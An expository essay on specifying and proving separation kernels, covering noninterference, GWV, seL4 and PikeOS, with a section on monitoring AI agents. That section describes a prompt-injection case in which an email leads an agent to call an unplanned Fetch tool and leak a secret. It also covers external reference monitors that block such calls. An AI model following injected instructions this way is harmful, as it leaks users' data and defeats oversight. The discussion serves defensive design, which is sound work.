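# Specification as the bottleneck in separation-kernel verification and in stating what an AI agent may do

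## Separation kernels, formal proof and agents that use tools

A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into isolated environments, or partitions, and lets information pass between them only along permitted channels. Manufacturers use these kernels in aircraft, military equipment and medical devices, where programs that deserve very different amounts of trust share a processor. In *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) compared twenty of them, and every one whose size they could find had fewer than ten thousand lines of code. It is feasible to prove mathematically that a kernel of that size does its job.

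A proof needs a formal specification, which states exactly, in a mathematical language, what the system must do. Writing one can take a lot of work. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, who worked on the commercial separation kernel PikeOS, called specification the new bottleneck in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012). People who deploy AI agents now face a related problem. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as mail, files or a command line, and anyone who wants a machine to check its conduct has to write down exactly what it may do.

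### Several programs on one aircraft computer

Airliners of the 1990s mostly gave each flight function its own computer, with separate ones for the autopilot, flight management, displays and yaw damping. John Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999) explains that this arrangement contained faults with almost no extra effort, because the computers shared very little. But it also meant that a large transport aircraft could have as many as fifty processors to buy, power, cool and maintain. Designers therefore began to put several functions on one shared computer, an approach called integrated modular avionics.

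Programs that share a processor can cause faults in each other. One program can overwrite another's memory, or keep the processor while another waits for it. Rushby cites the Phobos I spacecraft, which was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

Suppose an autopilot shares its processor with a routine that runs self-tests and shows the pilot purely informational messages. An autopilot malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe, so the autopilot's software needs Level A assurance, the highest level in DO-178B, the guideline for airborne software. If the self-test routine can corrupt the autopilot's memory, the routine needs Level A assurance too, and a designer may well leave it out because of the cost, even though it would make the aircraft safer. Partitions prevent this corruption, so each program can be certified at the level its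 own criticality requires.

Rushby proposed a benchmark for partitioning in aircraft computers, which is that the shared computer should confine faults as effectively as an idealized system in which every partition has its own processor and all communication runs over dedicated lines. The idea goes back to a paper on secrecy he had published eighteen years earlier.

### Separate machines joined by known wires

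Operating systems for classified work around 1980 relied on a security kernel that imposed one policy on everything. Under the usual policy, information could flow from a low classification to a high one but never back. A print spooler could not do its whole job under this policy. It had to run at the highest classification to read everyone's print files, and the rule against downward flow then stopped it from deleting a low-classified file after printing it. Designers therefore exempted the spooler and similar programs from the kernel's rule.

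Once a system contained such "trusted processes", a proof about the kernel no longer covered the whole system, and there was no theory of what an exempted program had to satisfy. Rushby (1981) wrote in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove!" His example was the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages in both directions between a highly classified system and a less classified one, with a human officer reviewing messages going down to the less classified system. But its builders chose a kernel that permitted only upward flow, and verifying the processes that bypassed it took far more resources than they had planned.

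Rushby's solution was to imagine the system as separate boxes joined by cables. His example was a device that encrypts traffic between a host computer and a network. A "red" component receives clear text from the host, a cryptographic unit encrypts it, and a "black" component puts the result on the network. Red and black also need a direct line for packet headers, so a small program called a censor checks that the traffic on that line looks like headers and not like user data. Red and black must be able to communicate only through the cryptographic unit and the censor.

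A separation kernel reproduces the boxes and cables on a single processor, so that software in a partition behaves as it would on a machine of its own. The kernel contains no rules about clear text or classification. The censor enforces those from its own partition, and the kernel only has to guarantee that partitions communicate solely through the intended channels. Rushby could point to a working kernel at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, that occupied about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer.

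He proposed to show that no third route exists by cutting the permitted ones. In software, a channel is a shared object, say X, which the sender writes and the receiver reads. Replacing X with X1 for the sender and X2 for the receiver cuts the channel. If one can then prove that the two partitions are completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

That leaves isolation itself to define. Take two partitions, RED and BLACK, and let REDABS(s) be the machine's state s as it appears to RED, in the form of a state of a private RED machine. BLACKABS(s) does the same for BLACK. When the kernel performs an operation on RED's behalf and the machine goes from state s to state s′, two equations must hold, where REDOP is the corresponding operation on RED's private machine:

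REDABS(s′) = REDOP(REDABS(s))

BLACKABS(s′) = BLACKABS(s)

RED gets the result that a private machine would have given, and nothing changes for BLACK. Four further conditions cover devices, outputs and the choice of the next operation. Rushby called the method proof of separability. He needed a new method because the existing techniques failed on a step as basic as handing the processor from RED to BLACK. The kernel must save RED's registers and load BLACK's, so a technique based only on which variables an operation touches rejects the handover, even though it is secure. In a companion report, *Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), Rushby found that neither of the two established methods could by itself verify even a toy kernel that did nothing but isolate.

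### From a property to running code

A formal proof about software starts from a property, stated in logic, and a model of the system's possible states and the operations that move it between them. The proof is a series of inferences showing that the model has the property, and a program called a proof checker verifies each inference. The proof covers all the model's behaviours, whereas a test tries only some of the system's behaviours.

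The aircraft, however, runs code, not a model. *Towards Formal Verification of a Separation Microkernel* (Butterfield, Sanán and Hinchey, 2013), a feasibility study with the European Space Agency, describes the usual way to connect the two. Verifiers first write an abstract model with simple data structures and prove the separation properties for that model. They then add detail layer by layer, towards the code, and show each time that the new layer refines the one above.

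Refinement rests on a relation that pairs each detailed state with the abstract state it represents. If c is paired with a, and the detailed layer can step from c to c′, then the abstract layer must be able to step from a to some a′ that is paired with c′. If the starting states are paired and this condition holds for every operation, everything the detailed layer can do has a counterpart in the abstract layer, and properties proved of the abstract model generally hold for the detailed one too. Even the abstract model is substantial. Butterfield and colleagues had already written more than 27 modules for theirs, covering the processor's registers, the hardware that controls access to memory, and basic cache behaviour, because separation depends on all of these.

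The microkernel seL4 has such a chain in some of its configurations, running from security theorems through a specification and the C code to the binary that the processor executes. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009 and report no functional defect in the verified code in more than fifteen years of testing and use since then. Small defects did turn up in boot code and in the assumptions about hardware and compiler, which the proof did not cover. The developers still test the verified code to find out whether the specification matches what they intended, which no proof against that specification can establish.

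### Why certifiers asked for proof

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, grades the evidence for a product on seven levels. In Zhao and colleagues' table of the levels, formal methods first appear at level five, where they apply only to the requirements. At level seven they also apply to the functional specification and the high-level design, but the low-level design can be semiformal, and an informal argument is enough for the implementation. The proofs of seL4 therefore go further than the top level requires.

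The US National Security Agency (NSA) set out detailed requirements for separation kernels in its Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007). The NSA wanted kernels that could keep classified and other valuable information apart on one machine, so it required vendors to supply a formal model of the security policy and a formal proof that the model corresponds to the formal part of the kernel's functional specification.

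Under this profile, nothing flows between partitions by default, and the customer supplies configuration data that specifies the permitted flows. The evaluation did not cover whether those flows suit the customer's purpose, so the system's designer and administrator had to settle that before deployment. In *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (2010), Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the profile, acknowledged that this places a responsibility on people outside the evaluated product.

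The drafting team struggled with the rule for reading the configuration, which can contain two tables, one for pairs of partitions and a finer one for individual programs and resources. For two years the draft required permission in both tables. Between August and October 2006 the team went through three more versions, including one, at the NSA's direction, in which an entry in the finer table could override the coarser one. Levin and colleagues judge the final rule to be more complicated and less strict than the original, and they suggest that vendors may simply implement the original.

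The profile was gone by the end of 2011, and the NSA reported difficulties with assurance maintenance (keeping the evidence valid as a product changes) in *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*. According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the agency still described separation kernels as a sound design choice and told industry to keep consulting the profile.

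### The five parts of a specification

"The specification" of a kernel can mean several different texts. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015) distinguishes policies and properties, which state requirements, from models, which represent the kernel. Seeing where the effort goes requires a finer division, because different people write the parts, and some parts must be written once while others must be written for every installation. An example is a toy kernel with two partitions, an autopilot and a maintenance log, and one channel, from the autopilot to the log.

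The *separation property* is the general theorem that one partition's actions cannot change what another can observe unless the policy permits a flow from the first to the second. It is not specific to the autopilot or the log, so it would apply unchanged to any other machine that runs the kernel.

The *communication policy* is specific to this aircraft. The engineer who assembles the system writes it, and its single entry, "autopilot to log", permits that flow and forbids all others. If the engineer writes the entry backwards, the kernel will enforce it as written.

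In the *abstract model*, the toy kernel's state consists of two memories, a message buffer and a marker for whose turn it is. The operations are send, receive and switch. The model omits page tables and interrupts, which have to be added during refinement.

*Auxiliary annotations* are statements that only the proof needs. For example, if the code for "send" copies a message byte by byte, someone has to state that after n rounds the first n bytes of the buffer match the message and the log's memory has not changed.

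The *environment model* contains the proof's assumptions, for instance that the hardware blocks every access outside the running partition's memory and that the compiler translates the code correctly. A device that writes directly to memory, bypassing that hardware, would make the first assumption false, though the theorem would still be mathematically valid. The Malvern kernel's designers faced this hazard and excluded direct memory access from the system.

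### Agents, injected instructions and monitors

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model receives a task and produces a request to call a tool, for example to open an email. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. The user's instructions and a stranger's email thus end up in the same input, and the model may follow instructions in either. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this by planting instructions in data that the agent will read.

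*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent plans to read an email and then store a summary. The model instead treats the email as an instruction to call Fetch, a tool that is not part of the plan, and to pass it a secret from the agent's memory. Aljumaily (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, concludes that the weakness is structural and that better wording of the agent's instructions will not fix it.

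The alternative is to put a check outside the model. A reference monitor is a component that checks every action before it happens and allows or refuses it under a policy. The idea is much older than agents, and kernel designers have firm views on what makes a monitor trustworthy. In Zhao's summary, it must be impossible to bypass, run on every access and not just the first, be protected from unauthorized changes, and be small enough to verify. In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and the tools and compares each request with an agent policy, which is a set of machine-checkable rules. A call that the monitor refuses does not run, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. Researchers have built several languages for writing these policies.

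Aljumaily compared such monitors with defences inside the prompt, partly by simulation. Against a persistent attacker who adapts, attack success eventually reached 100 percent for every combination of in-prompt guardrails, while a monitor tied to the task kept severe actions at zero. The 100 percent figure follows from an assumption about how fast guardrails erode and was not measured on a real system. The zero is easier to believe, because a fixed rule does not weaken when the model does. Some harm remained with the monitor, 0.69 on a ten-point scale. Calling in a human reviewer whenever untrusted data had influenced a request cut the remaining harm by 62 percent.

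Researchers have also begun to define what a monitored agent should guarantee. Like Rushby's 1981 paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) uses an idealized system as the standard for the real one. It compares an agent that contains a language model with a reference agent that simply follows the plan, both under the same monitor. The two agents start with the same memory and trusted inputs, while the attacker chooses the untrusted content. Most set-ups that fail do so because the monitor allows an injected call that the reference agent could not have made.

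A supplier could prove a theorem of this kind once and sell the monitor to thousands of customers, much as a kernel vendor does. But the supplier cannot know that one firm's agent may mail invoices to the accountant but must never mail the payroll, or that the firm's "share" button also notifies people outside the company. Whoever deploys the agent therefore has to write at least some of the five parts.

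## Stating exactly what separation means

The separation property is hard to define correctly. Computer scientists published an influential definition in 1982 and were still finding faults in its successors twenty-five years later. The property nevertheless looks like the easiest of the five parts of a specification to write, because it fits in one sentence and the supplier of a kernel needs to write it only once.

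Zhao and colleagues list four requirements under the word "separation". Data separation keeps programs in one partition from modifying another partition's programs and data. Partitions usually have to communicate, so information flow security relaxes this and lets information pass, but only along authorized channels. Temporal separation requires the kernel to clean resources that partitions use in turn before the next partition uses them. Damage limitation, which stops a failure in one partition from spreading, follows from the other three. The long dispute over what separation means has been about information flow.

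### Access rights and their gaps

The property can be written as a table of access rights. In the toy kernel with an autopilot and a maintenance log, the autopilot may write to the message buffer, the log may read it, and neither may access the other's memory. Bell and La Padula's influential model of military security works this way. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes two weaknesses in the model. First, it leaves "observe" and "alter" undefined, so a perverse designer can swap their meanings and satisfy every rule with a system that sends secrets to lower security levels. Second, it leaves out the table itself, which sits in memory and which programs can ask to change. Two of the operations that Bell and La Padula specified for such requests let secrets through.

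### Deleting actions and comparing outputs

Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition, called noninterference, compares two runs of the same machine without referring to any mechanism. In the first run, every party does whatever it likes. The second run repeats the first without the actions of parties that are not allowed to influence a certain observer. If the observer's output ever differs between the two runs, one of the removed actions influenced the observer, and the machine is insecure.

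To write this exactly, let step(s, a) be the state that follows when action a happens in state s, and let output(s, a) be the result that a returns to whoever performed it. If α is a sequence of actions, run(s, α) is the state after all of them. Write u → v when the policy lets u influence v; every party may influence itself. Then purge(α, v) is the sequence α without the actions of every party u for which u → v does not hold. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α from the initial state s0 and every further action a by any party v,

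output(run(s0, α), a) = output(run(s0, purge(α, v)), a)

In the toy kernel, the log is not allowed to influence the autopilot. Suppose the autopilot sends a message, the log erases an old entry, and the autopilot then asks for the altitude. Purging this sequence for the autopilot removes the log's action, and the autopilot must get the same altitude with or without that action.

The equation has to hold for infinitely many sequences, so nobody can check it case by case. Verifiers use a technique called unwinding, which replaces the equation with conditions on single steps. They first decide, for each party u, which states look the same to u, written s ~u t. Rushby's version then has three conditions:

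- *Output consistency*: if two states look the same to u, any action by u returns the same output in both. If s ~u t and u performs a, then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- *Step consistency*: if two states look the same to u, they still look the same to u after the same action, whoever performs it. If s ~u t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a).
- *Local respect*: an action by a party that may not influence u leaves the state looking the same to u. In symbols, s ~u step(s, a).

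Comparing a run of the full sequence with a run of the purged sequence shows why these conditions are enough. Both runs start in the same state. Step consistency keeps the two states looking the same to the observer when an action occurs in both runs, and local respect does so when an action occurs only in the full run. The final states therefore look the same to the observer, and output consistency ensures that their outputs are equal.

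Rushby's 1981 equations for RED and BLACK fit this pattern. If two states look the same to BLACK whenever BLACKABS has the same value in both, then the equation BLACKABS(s′) = BLACKABS(s) is the local respect condition for an operation by RED.

A verifier still has to choose the relation ~u, which takes considerable ingenuity, as Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues note in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*. Rushby proved that every secure machine has a suitable relation by treating two states as the same to u whenever no future sequence of actions would let u tell them apart. This construction is little help in practice, because a verifier who could work out all those futures would hardly need the relation.

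### A permitted release that the definition forbids

A system might have three partitions called High, Downgrader and Low. High may send to Downgrader, and Downgrader may send to Low, but High may not send directly to Low. Downgrader could be a guard program that reviews classified material before release.

The following machine, adapted from one in Eggert and colleagues' paper, respects this policy in any ordinary sense. Action h files a report in High. Action d makes Downgrader announce whether High has ever filed a report. Action l lets Low read the announcement, which is 1 if Downgrader has announced a report and 0 otherwise.

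Let h and d happen in that order, and then let Low read. Low gets 1. To apply the definition, purge the sequence h d for Low. High may not influence Low, so h goes and d stays. In the purged run there is no report for Downgrader to announce:

output(run(s0, h d), l) = 1

output(run(s0, d), l) = 0

The outputs differ, so the machine counts as insecure, even though Downgrader did only what the policy permits. Adding High → Low to the policy would make the outputs acceptable, but it would also allow Low to read High's files directly.

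Rushby argued that the simple definition makes sense only for transitive policies, in which u → w holds whenever u → v and v → w do. He also proved that the transitive policies are exactly the policies of military classification. The encryption device that led him to separation kernels has an intransitive policy, because red may reach black through the cryptographic unit and the censor but not directly. His earlier technique of cutting the permitted channels and proving isolation did not solve the problem either, because by 1992 other researchers had found a subtle flaw in it, although the method for proving complete isolation had survived with minor corrections.

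### Working backwards from the observer

Goguen and Meseguer saw the problem in their original paper and proposed a solution, but they recognized in their next paper that it was incorrect. In 1987, Haigh and Young published a definition that handles the downgrader. It deletes an action by High only if no later action by Downgrader could have passed its effects on.

Rushby's formal version works backward through the sequence of actions and keeps a list of parties, which at first contains only the observer. If the party behind an action may influence anyone on the list, the action stays and the party joins the list. Otherwise the action is removed. This function, called ipurge (for intransitive purge), replaces purge in the security equation.

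For h d and the observer Low, the list starts as {Low}. Downgrader may influence Low, so d stays and the list becomes {Low, Downgrader}. High may influence Downgrader, so h stays too. Nothing is removed, so the two runs are identical and the machine passes. For the sequence d h, going backwards, h comes first, when the list contains only Low, so h is removed and only d remains. Low must therefore read the same thing after d h as after d alone, so a report High files after the last announcement has to stay hidden from Low.

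Only one of the step conditions changes, and that is step consistency. The initial state and the state after h look the same to Low, but d makes them look different, which violates the original condition. Rushby's weaker condition requires two states to look the same to an observer after an action only if they looked the same beforehand to both the observer and the party performing the action. The two states already looked different to Downgrader, which performs d, so the machine satisfies the weaker condition.

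Haigh and Young had proposed step conditions that Rushby argued were either wrong or nearly useless. In his counterexample, U and V each set a register, W stores the sum of the two registers in a third, and X outputs the third. U and V may influence X only through W, and this machine obeys that restriction. Because Haigh and Young kept the full step consistency condition, they would have to count the registers of U and V as visible to X. Their conditions would then not distinguish this machine from an insecure one in which X reads those two registers directly. After so many failed attempts, Rushby had a program check the proof of his own theorem.

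The repaired definition does not limit what Downgrader releases. If High files a hundred reports and Downgrader then acts once, ipurge keeps all hundred, so a machine that gives Low the full text of every report counts as secure under the definition.

### An order that neither downgrader knew

Van der Meyden found that the repaired definition also accepts flows it should exclude. Suppose there are two high partitions, H1 and H2, and each has its own downgrader, D1 or D2, which may send to Low. H1 may not influence D2, and H2 may not influence D1. Now consider two sequences that differ only in which high partition acted first:

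h1 h2 d1 d2

h2 h1 d1 d2

Working backwards from Low, ipurge keeps every action in both sequences. The purged sequences still differ, so the definition allows Low's observations to differ too, and a machine that reveals to Low whether H1 or H2 acted first counts as secure. However, the policy lets D1 know only about H1, and D2 only about H2. The machine therefore gives Low information that its two sources, the downgraders, could not have worked out even by pooling everything the policy lets them know.

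In van der Meyden (2007), *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, the alternatives start from the most that each party may know. Under TA-security (the letters stand for transmission of information about actions), a party that acts passes on everything it may know at that moment, along with the fact that it acted, to everyone it may influence. If ta(α, u) is the most that u may know after α, and party v then performs a, the rule is:

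ta(αa, u) = ta(α, u) if v may not influence u

ta(αa, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, v), a) otherwise

A machine is TA-secure if u observes the same thing after any two sequences that give u the same value of ta. In the example, D1's record contains h1 and D2's contains h2, whichever came first. Low's record is therefore the same after both sequences, so the machine that reveals the order to Low is not TA-secure.

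Van der Meyden also defined a stricter version, TO-security, in which a party may pass on only what it has observed. If a Downgrader sees nothing of High's activity but its action still causes Low to receive information about that activity, TA-security allows this and TO-security does not. Which version is right depends on whether the downgrader must see what it releases, as a guard releasing documents should, or may pass it on unseen, as a courier may with a sealed envelope.

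Eggert and colleagues worked out how hard it is for a program to decide whether a finite-state machine satisfies each version. The table shows their results next to the verdicts on the three machines.

| Definition | High's report reaches Low through Downgrader | Low finds out which high partition acted first | Downgrader passes on something it never observed | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
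| Simple purge | rejects | rejects | rejects | yes, in polynomial time |
| TO-security | accepts | rejects | rejects | no |
| TA-security | accepts | rejects | accepts | yes, in polynomial time |
| Intransitive purge | accepts | accepts | accepts | yes, in polynomial time |

No general algorithm can decide whether a system is TO-secure, even for a fixed policy with four parties. All four definitions agree on transitive policies, so they differ only when a system has something like a downgrader. Roscoe and Goldsmith had also criticized the intransitive purge, on other grounds, and proposed definitions based on whether Low's view of the system is deterministic.

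Existing proofs that established Rushby's step conditions had already excluded the ordering leak, although the theorem as Rushby stated it did not. This follows from van der Meyden (2015), which proved that those conditions are sound and complete for TA-security.

### Memory segments instead of actions

The avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins took a different approach, stating separation in terms of the contents of memory. Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet (2003) set out the property in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy*, and it became known as GWV, after their initials. Each partition has a fixed set of named memory segments, segs(partition). For each segment, dia(seg) ("direct interaction allowed") lists the segments that are allowed to affect it directly.

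The property compares two states s and t in which the same partition P is running. Suppose that seg has the same value in both, and that so does every segment in

dia(seg) ∩ segs(P)

Then seg must also have the same value after the next step from s as after the next step from t. This means a segment's new value can depend only on its old value and on the segments of the running partition that the policy lists as its sources.

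Suppose the autopilot has two segments, an outbox and its navigation data, and the log has an inbox that only the outbox may affect. Two states that differ only in the navigation data must lead to the same inbox contents. A segment may still change when no other partition affects it, so the property allows a free-running counter. The property takes about ten lines in the language of the ACL2 theorem prover.

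Greve and colleagues wanted a separation property that people could use in proofs about larger systems, and they tried it on a firewall. Partition f passes data to partition b through a segment called outbox, and b must never receive sensitive data. They called a segment "black" if it contains nothing sensitive. They left sensitivity undefined and assumed only some rules for it, such as that a system in which every segment is black stays that way. They also assumed that f never turns a black outbox into a non-black one and that no other partition can write to it. They proved from these assumptions and the separation property that if b's segments are black at the start, they remain black after any number of steps. According to Rockwell Collins (2004), work on the firewall proof led the team to this formulation of separation. Van der Meyden's *Remarks on the GWV Firewall* (2010) gives a simpler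 and more general version of the result.

### What GWV left unsaid

The GWV security policy is ten lines of formal logic, but readers could still misread it. When Alves-Foss and Taylor compared it with other policies in *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy* (2004), they had to ask GWV's creators what several of the terms meant.

One of these was "step", which sounds like a single instruction but can cover everything a partition does from when the kernel loads it until the kernel saves its state again. A partition could therefore write a forbidden value to a device's memory and restore the proper one before its turn ended. The theorem would still be true, even though the device might already have acted on the forbidden value.

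Ordinary processors also limit how freely the function dia can be defined. Greve and colleagues had presented control over individual segments as an advantage over an earlier formulation that dealt only with whole partitions. But a partition that can read two segments can copy either one into a register and write it out again, and the hardware keeps no record of where the value came from. Alves-Foss and Taylor therefore added a condition that a partition that may use one of its segments to change a target may use all of them, which gives up much of the finer control over sources.

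Alves-Foss and Taylor's most telling example adds an untrusted audit program that needs to read the same source segment as the firewall. GWV's policy function, dia, lists which segments may affect the outbox but not which program may carry the data, so the audit program can bypass the firewall and write to the outbox itself. Greve and colleagues' firewall proof rules this out by assuming that the source segment belongs to the firewall's partition alone. That assumption is specific to one configuration, and someone who reuses the separation property elsewhere can easily leave it out. Alves-Foss and Taylor suggested adding the partition's identity to dia, though they did not consider the flaws they found major.

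They also asked whether GWV is at least as strong as noninterference, since otherwise a kernel could satisfy it and still contain hidden channels, and they offered a proof that GWV maps to noninterference. Later work in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant made the comparison precise by showing that every system that satisfies GWV also satisfies Rushby's noninterference, while the converse needs the extra assumption that each partition has at most one segment. GWV is therefore the stronger property, but it still allows the audit program to bypass the firewall. This is consistent with noninterference because, at the level of partitions, the entries in dia amount to a policy that lets the audit program influence b, and the system enforces that policy.

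### Secrets that were there from the start

Purging can also miss leaks of secrets that are already in memory when the kernel starts. Suppose High's memory contains an encryption key at startup, and a faulty kernel shows the key to Low. Both runs in the noninterference equation start from the same state s0, so Low sees the same key in both, the outputs agree, and the machine passes.

Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* added a property called nonleakage, which covers the contents of memory but not whether an action took place. It compares runs from two different starting states. If the states differ only in High's key, and High may not send to Low by any route, Low must be unable to tell the runs apart. The paper calls the combination of noninterference and nonleakage "noninfluence."

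In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues prove a form of nonleakage for the seL4 kernel. When seL4 serves as a separation kernel, partitions take turns on a fixed schedule. The scheduler always has access to a record of which partitions have run and for how many timer ticks, and it can influence every partition, so there is no point in requiring that a partition be unable to detect whether another has run. The theorem compares two reachable states, s and t. For a partition p and a number of steps n, let sources(n, s, p) be the partitions that may influence p during those steps, directly or through others. If s and t look the same to all of these partitions and to the scheduler, then the states the kernel reaches from s and t after n steps look the same to p.

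Under nonleakage, a partition can still learn that other partitions exist and can track time in timer ticks. The theorem does not cover fine-grained timing.

### Fitting the theory to PikeOS

Rushby's model assumes that an action happens all at once and belongs to a known party, but neither assumption holds in a real kernel. A system call can stop halfway. The kernel also has to look up which partition is running to determine whose call it is, so the same call can belong to different partitions in different states.

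In *Formal Specification of a Generic Separation Kernel*, Verbeek, Schmaltz and colleagues report that when they worked on the certification of PikeOS, the existing theories were too far from the real kernel to apply directly. In their model, for example, sending a message takes up to three stages. The kernel checks whether the policy permits the message, waits if the receiver is not ready, and then transfers the data. An interrupt after any stage can give the processor to another partition. The kernel can also abandon the message after the check and send out error codes, which also convey information.

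Verbeek and colleagues kept Rushby's definition of intransitive noninterference and built a more detailed model around it, called CISK (Controlled Interruptible Separation Kernel), which has four layers. The first describes a kernel with interrupts and switches between partitions. The second adds a policy and the separation theorem. The third splits calls into stages and restricts the proof to realistic sequences, so it doesn't have to cover transfers that skipped their policy check. The fourth lets the kernel delay or abort a call, which adds conditions to prove. Anyone who shows that a particular kernel is an instance of CISK gets the separation theorem without proving it again, and Verbeek and colleagues did this for a simple kernel with messages and events.

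### The policy as a parameter

All these definitions take the policy as a parameter. The relation → in noninterference and the function dia in GWV can each be any list of permitted flows, and the theorem then holds for that list.

The list is short. With n partitions there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and each needs a yes or a no, so five partitions require twenty decisions, most of which will be no. The list also cannot change while the system runs. In GWV, dia depends only on a segment's name, not on the machine's state. Kernels that follow ARINC 653, an avionics standard for partitioned systems, fix their partitions and channels when the system is built.

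The engineer who configures a system may never write the list in this form. In the CISK example, Verbeek and colleagues derive it from configuration data that records which partition may access which object. In seL4 it follows from capabilities, unforgeable references that carry access rights to kernel objects. For each partition, Murray and colleagues collect everything it can read, directly or through the kernel's responses. If partition 1 can affect anything in partition 2's collection, the list contains 1 → 2. In their example, partition 2 can read a page of partition 1's memory and partition 1 can send notifications to partition 2, so the list contains 1 → 2 but not 2 → 1.

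A derived list can contain more than the engineer had in mind. If two partitions communicate through one of seL4's synchronous endpoints, where the sender waits for the receiver, information flows both ways, so the list has to include both directions. The list also has to let the scheduler influence every partition, but no partition may influence the scheduler, because otherwise any partition could reach any other through it.

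The seL4 theorem also holds only for certain configurations. No partition may hand capabilities to another. All interrupts except the timer's must be off, so device drivers have to poll their devices. Devices may not write directly to memory. Murray and colleagues discovered another condition during the proof. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own capability could detect whether another partition still holds one. To prevent this, the set-up must keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no partition can reach it, which means nobody can remove a channel between partitions while the system is running.

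Even a correct list of permitted flows can allow more than the engineer intends. *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2015) models message delivery in ARINC 653 kernels with a separate party called the transmitter. A channel from a to b becomes two entries in the list, a → transmitter and transmitter → b. A second channel from c to d adds c → transmitter and transmitter → d. Intransitive noninterference then permits a to influence d through the transmitter, although no channel connects them. The only thing preventing a misdelivery is the detailed description of how the transmitter copies messages from a channel's source to that channel's own destinations.

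The list also doesn't cover what the messages mean. The entry Downgrader → Low is the same whether Downgrader may release one approved sentence or a whole archive. A kernel's supplier can leave that distinction to whoever writes Downgrader. But when an AI agent may pass on only some of what it has read, most of its policy consists of specifying which information it may pass on.

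## Modelling a kernel and its invariants, and where the effort goes

The separation property and the communication policy are short, but the abstract model and the auxiliary annotations can run to thousands of lines. The people who verified PikeOS called specification the bottleneck, particularly because of the annotations.

### Annotating a kernel already in use

The PikeOS kernel runs in certified components of the Airbus A350 and A400M. Baumann and colleagues verified core parts of the kernel in the German research project Verisoft XT. Customers already relied on PikeOS, so the researchers could not rewrite its code to make the proofs easier. They considered only a single processor, but even on one processor the kernel can interrupt a thread (a running sequence of instructions) during a system call and switch to another.

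The verification used VCC, a tool from Microsoft Research. The engineer writes annotations into the C code, VCC turns the annotated code into logical formulas, and an automatic prover tries to prove them. The engineer can influence the proof only by changing the annotations.

Many annotations are function contracts, which have a precondition that must hold when the function starts and a postcondition that must hold when it returns. For a function that finds the smallest number in an array, the precondition is that the array is in memory and has at least one element. The postcondition is that the result is no larger than any element and is itself an element. Without the requirement that the result be an element, a function that always returns the lowest number the machine can represent would satisfy the contract.

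Baumann and colleagues divide the work into three phases. The engineer formalizes the requirements as annotations, adds auxiliary annotations that describe the boundaries between functions, and then has the tool check each function separately. When a check fails, the engineer usually has to change the annotations, so the phases repeat until every function passes.

Checking single functions had become manageable by 2012. Complicated algorithms caused little trouble either, because the developers of PikeOS had kept the code simple. Baumann and colleagues concluded that specification now held back the verification of large systems. Vague requirements caused them some trouble, but they located the bottleneck mainly in the auxiliary annotations and the interfaces between functions, which were not customer requirements.

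### A priority that changes during the call

PikeOS has extensive documentation, but it leaves many details implicit. One example is the system call with which a thread changes its own priority. According to the manual, the call sets the current thread's priority to a value newprio, limits invalid or excessive values to a maximum for the task (the MCP), and returns the thread's previous priority. An engineer might translate this into the postcondition

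result = old(priority)

priority = min(newprio, MCP)

where old(priority) is the thread's priority when the call began.

This contract fails if another thread changes the priority during the call. Suppose a thread with priority 10 makes a call to raise it to 15, and the MCP is 20. Before the kernel makes the change, it switches to another thread, which sets the first thread's priority to 12. When the original call resumes, it replaces 12 with 15 and returns 12, but the contract requires it to return 10. If the switch instead comes just after the change, and the other thread sets the priority to 8, the first thread has priority 8 when its call returns, but the contract requires 15. The code is correct in both cases, but "current priority" has no fixed meaning when other calls can change the priority midway.

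Baumann and colleagues' abstract model treats each uninterrupted stretch of a system call as one transition. In such a model, the contract can refer to the single transition that changes the priority. The call returns the priority from immediately before that transition, and the new priority holds immediately after it. The contract then doesn't specify what the priority will be when the call returns.

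The manual is also unclear about invalid priorities. Read literally, it could mean that a thread asking for a priority of −5 gets the maximum. The developers may be able to say what they intended. The engineer can also check the code, but a specification derived from code may repeat the code's mistakes.

### Two contracts for one square root

Two contracts with exactly the same meaning can differ in how useful they are. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a function that computes the square root r of a non-negative integer x, rounded down. One possible postcondition is

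r² ≤ x and (r + 1)² > x

Another is

y² ≤ x for every y from 0 to r, and z² > x for every non-negative z greater than r

For x = 10, both allow only r = 3.

Suppose another function calls this one to test whether x is prime. It tries divisors only up to r, so its proof relies on every number above r having a square above x. The longer postcondition contains this fact directly. The shorter one contains it only for r + 1, so the prover must derive that larger numbers have larger squares, which an automatic prover may fail to do. But the shorter postcondition is easier to prove for the square-root function, because it involves only two squares. An engineer may not find out which version works better until the proof of a calling function fails.

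### Contracts that depend on each other

When VCC checks a function that calls others, it uses their contracts and ignores their code. Every function therefore needs a contract, including small helpers that nobody would treat as separate modules. In practice, the engineer has to choose contracts of intermediate strength, which means thinking about several functions at once. Very strong contracts are hard to prove, and very weak ones make it hard to prove anything about the callers. This makes it impractical to work down from the top of the program, giving each function the weakest contract its callers need, or up from the bottom, giving each the strongest contract it satisfies.

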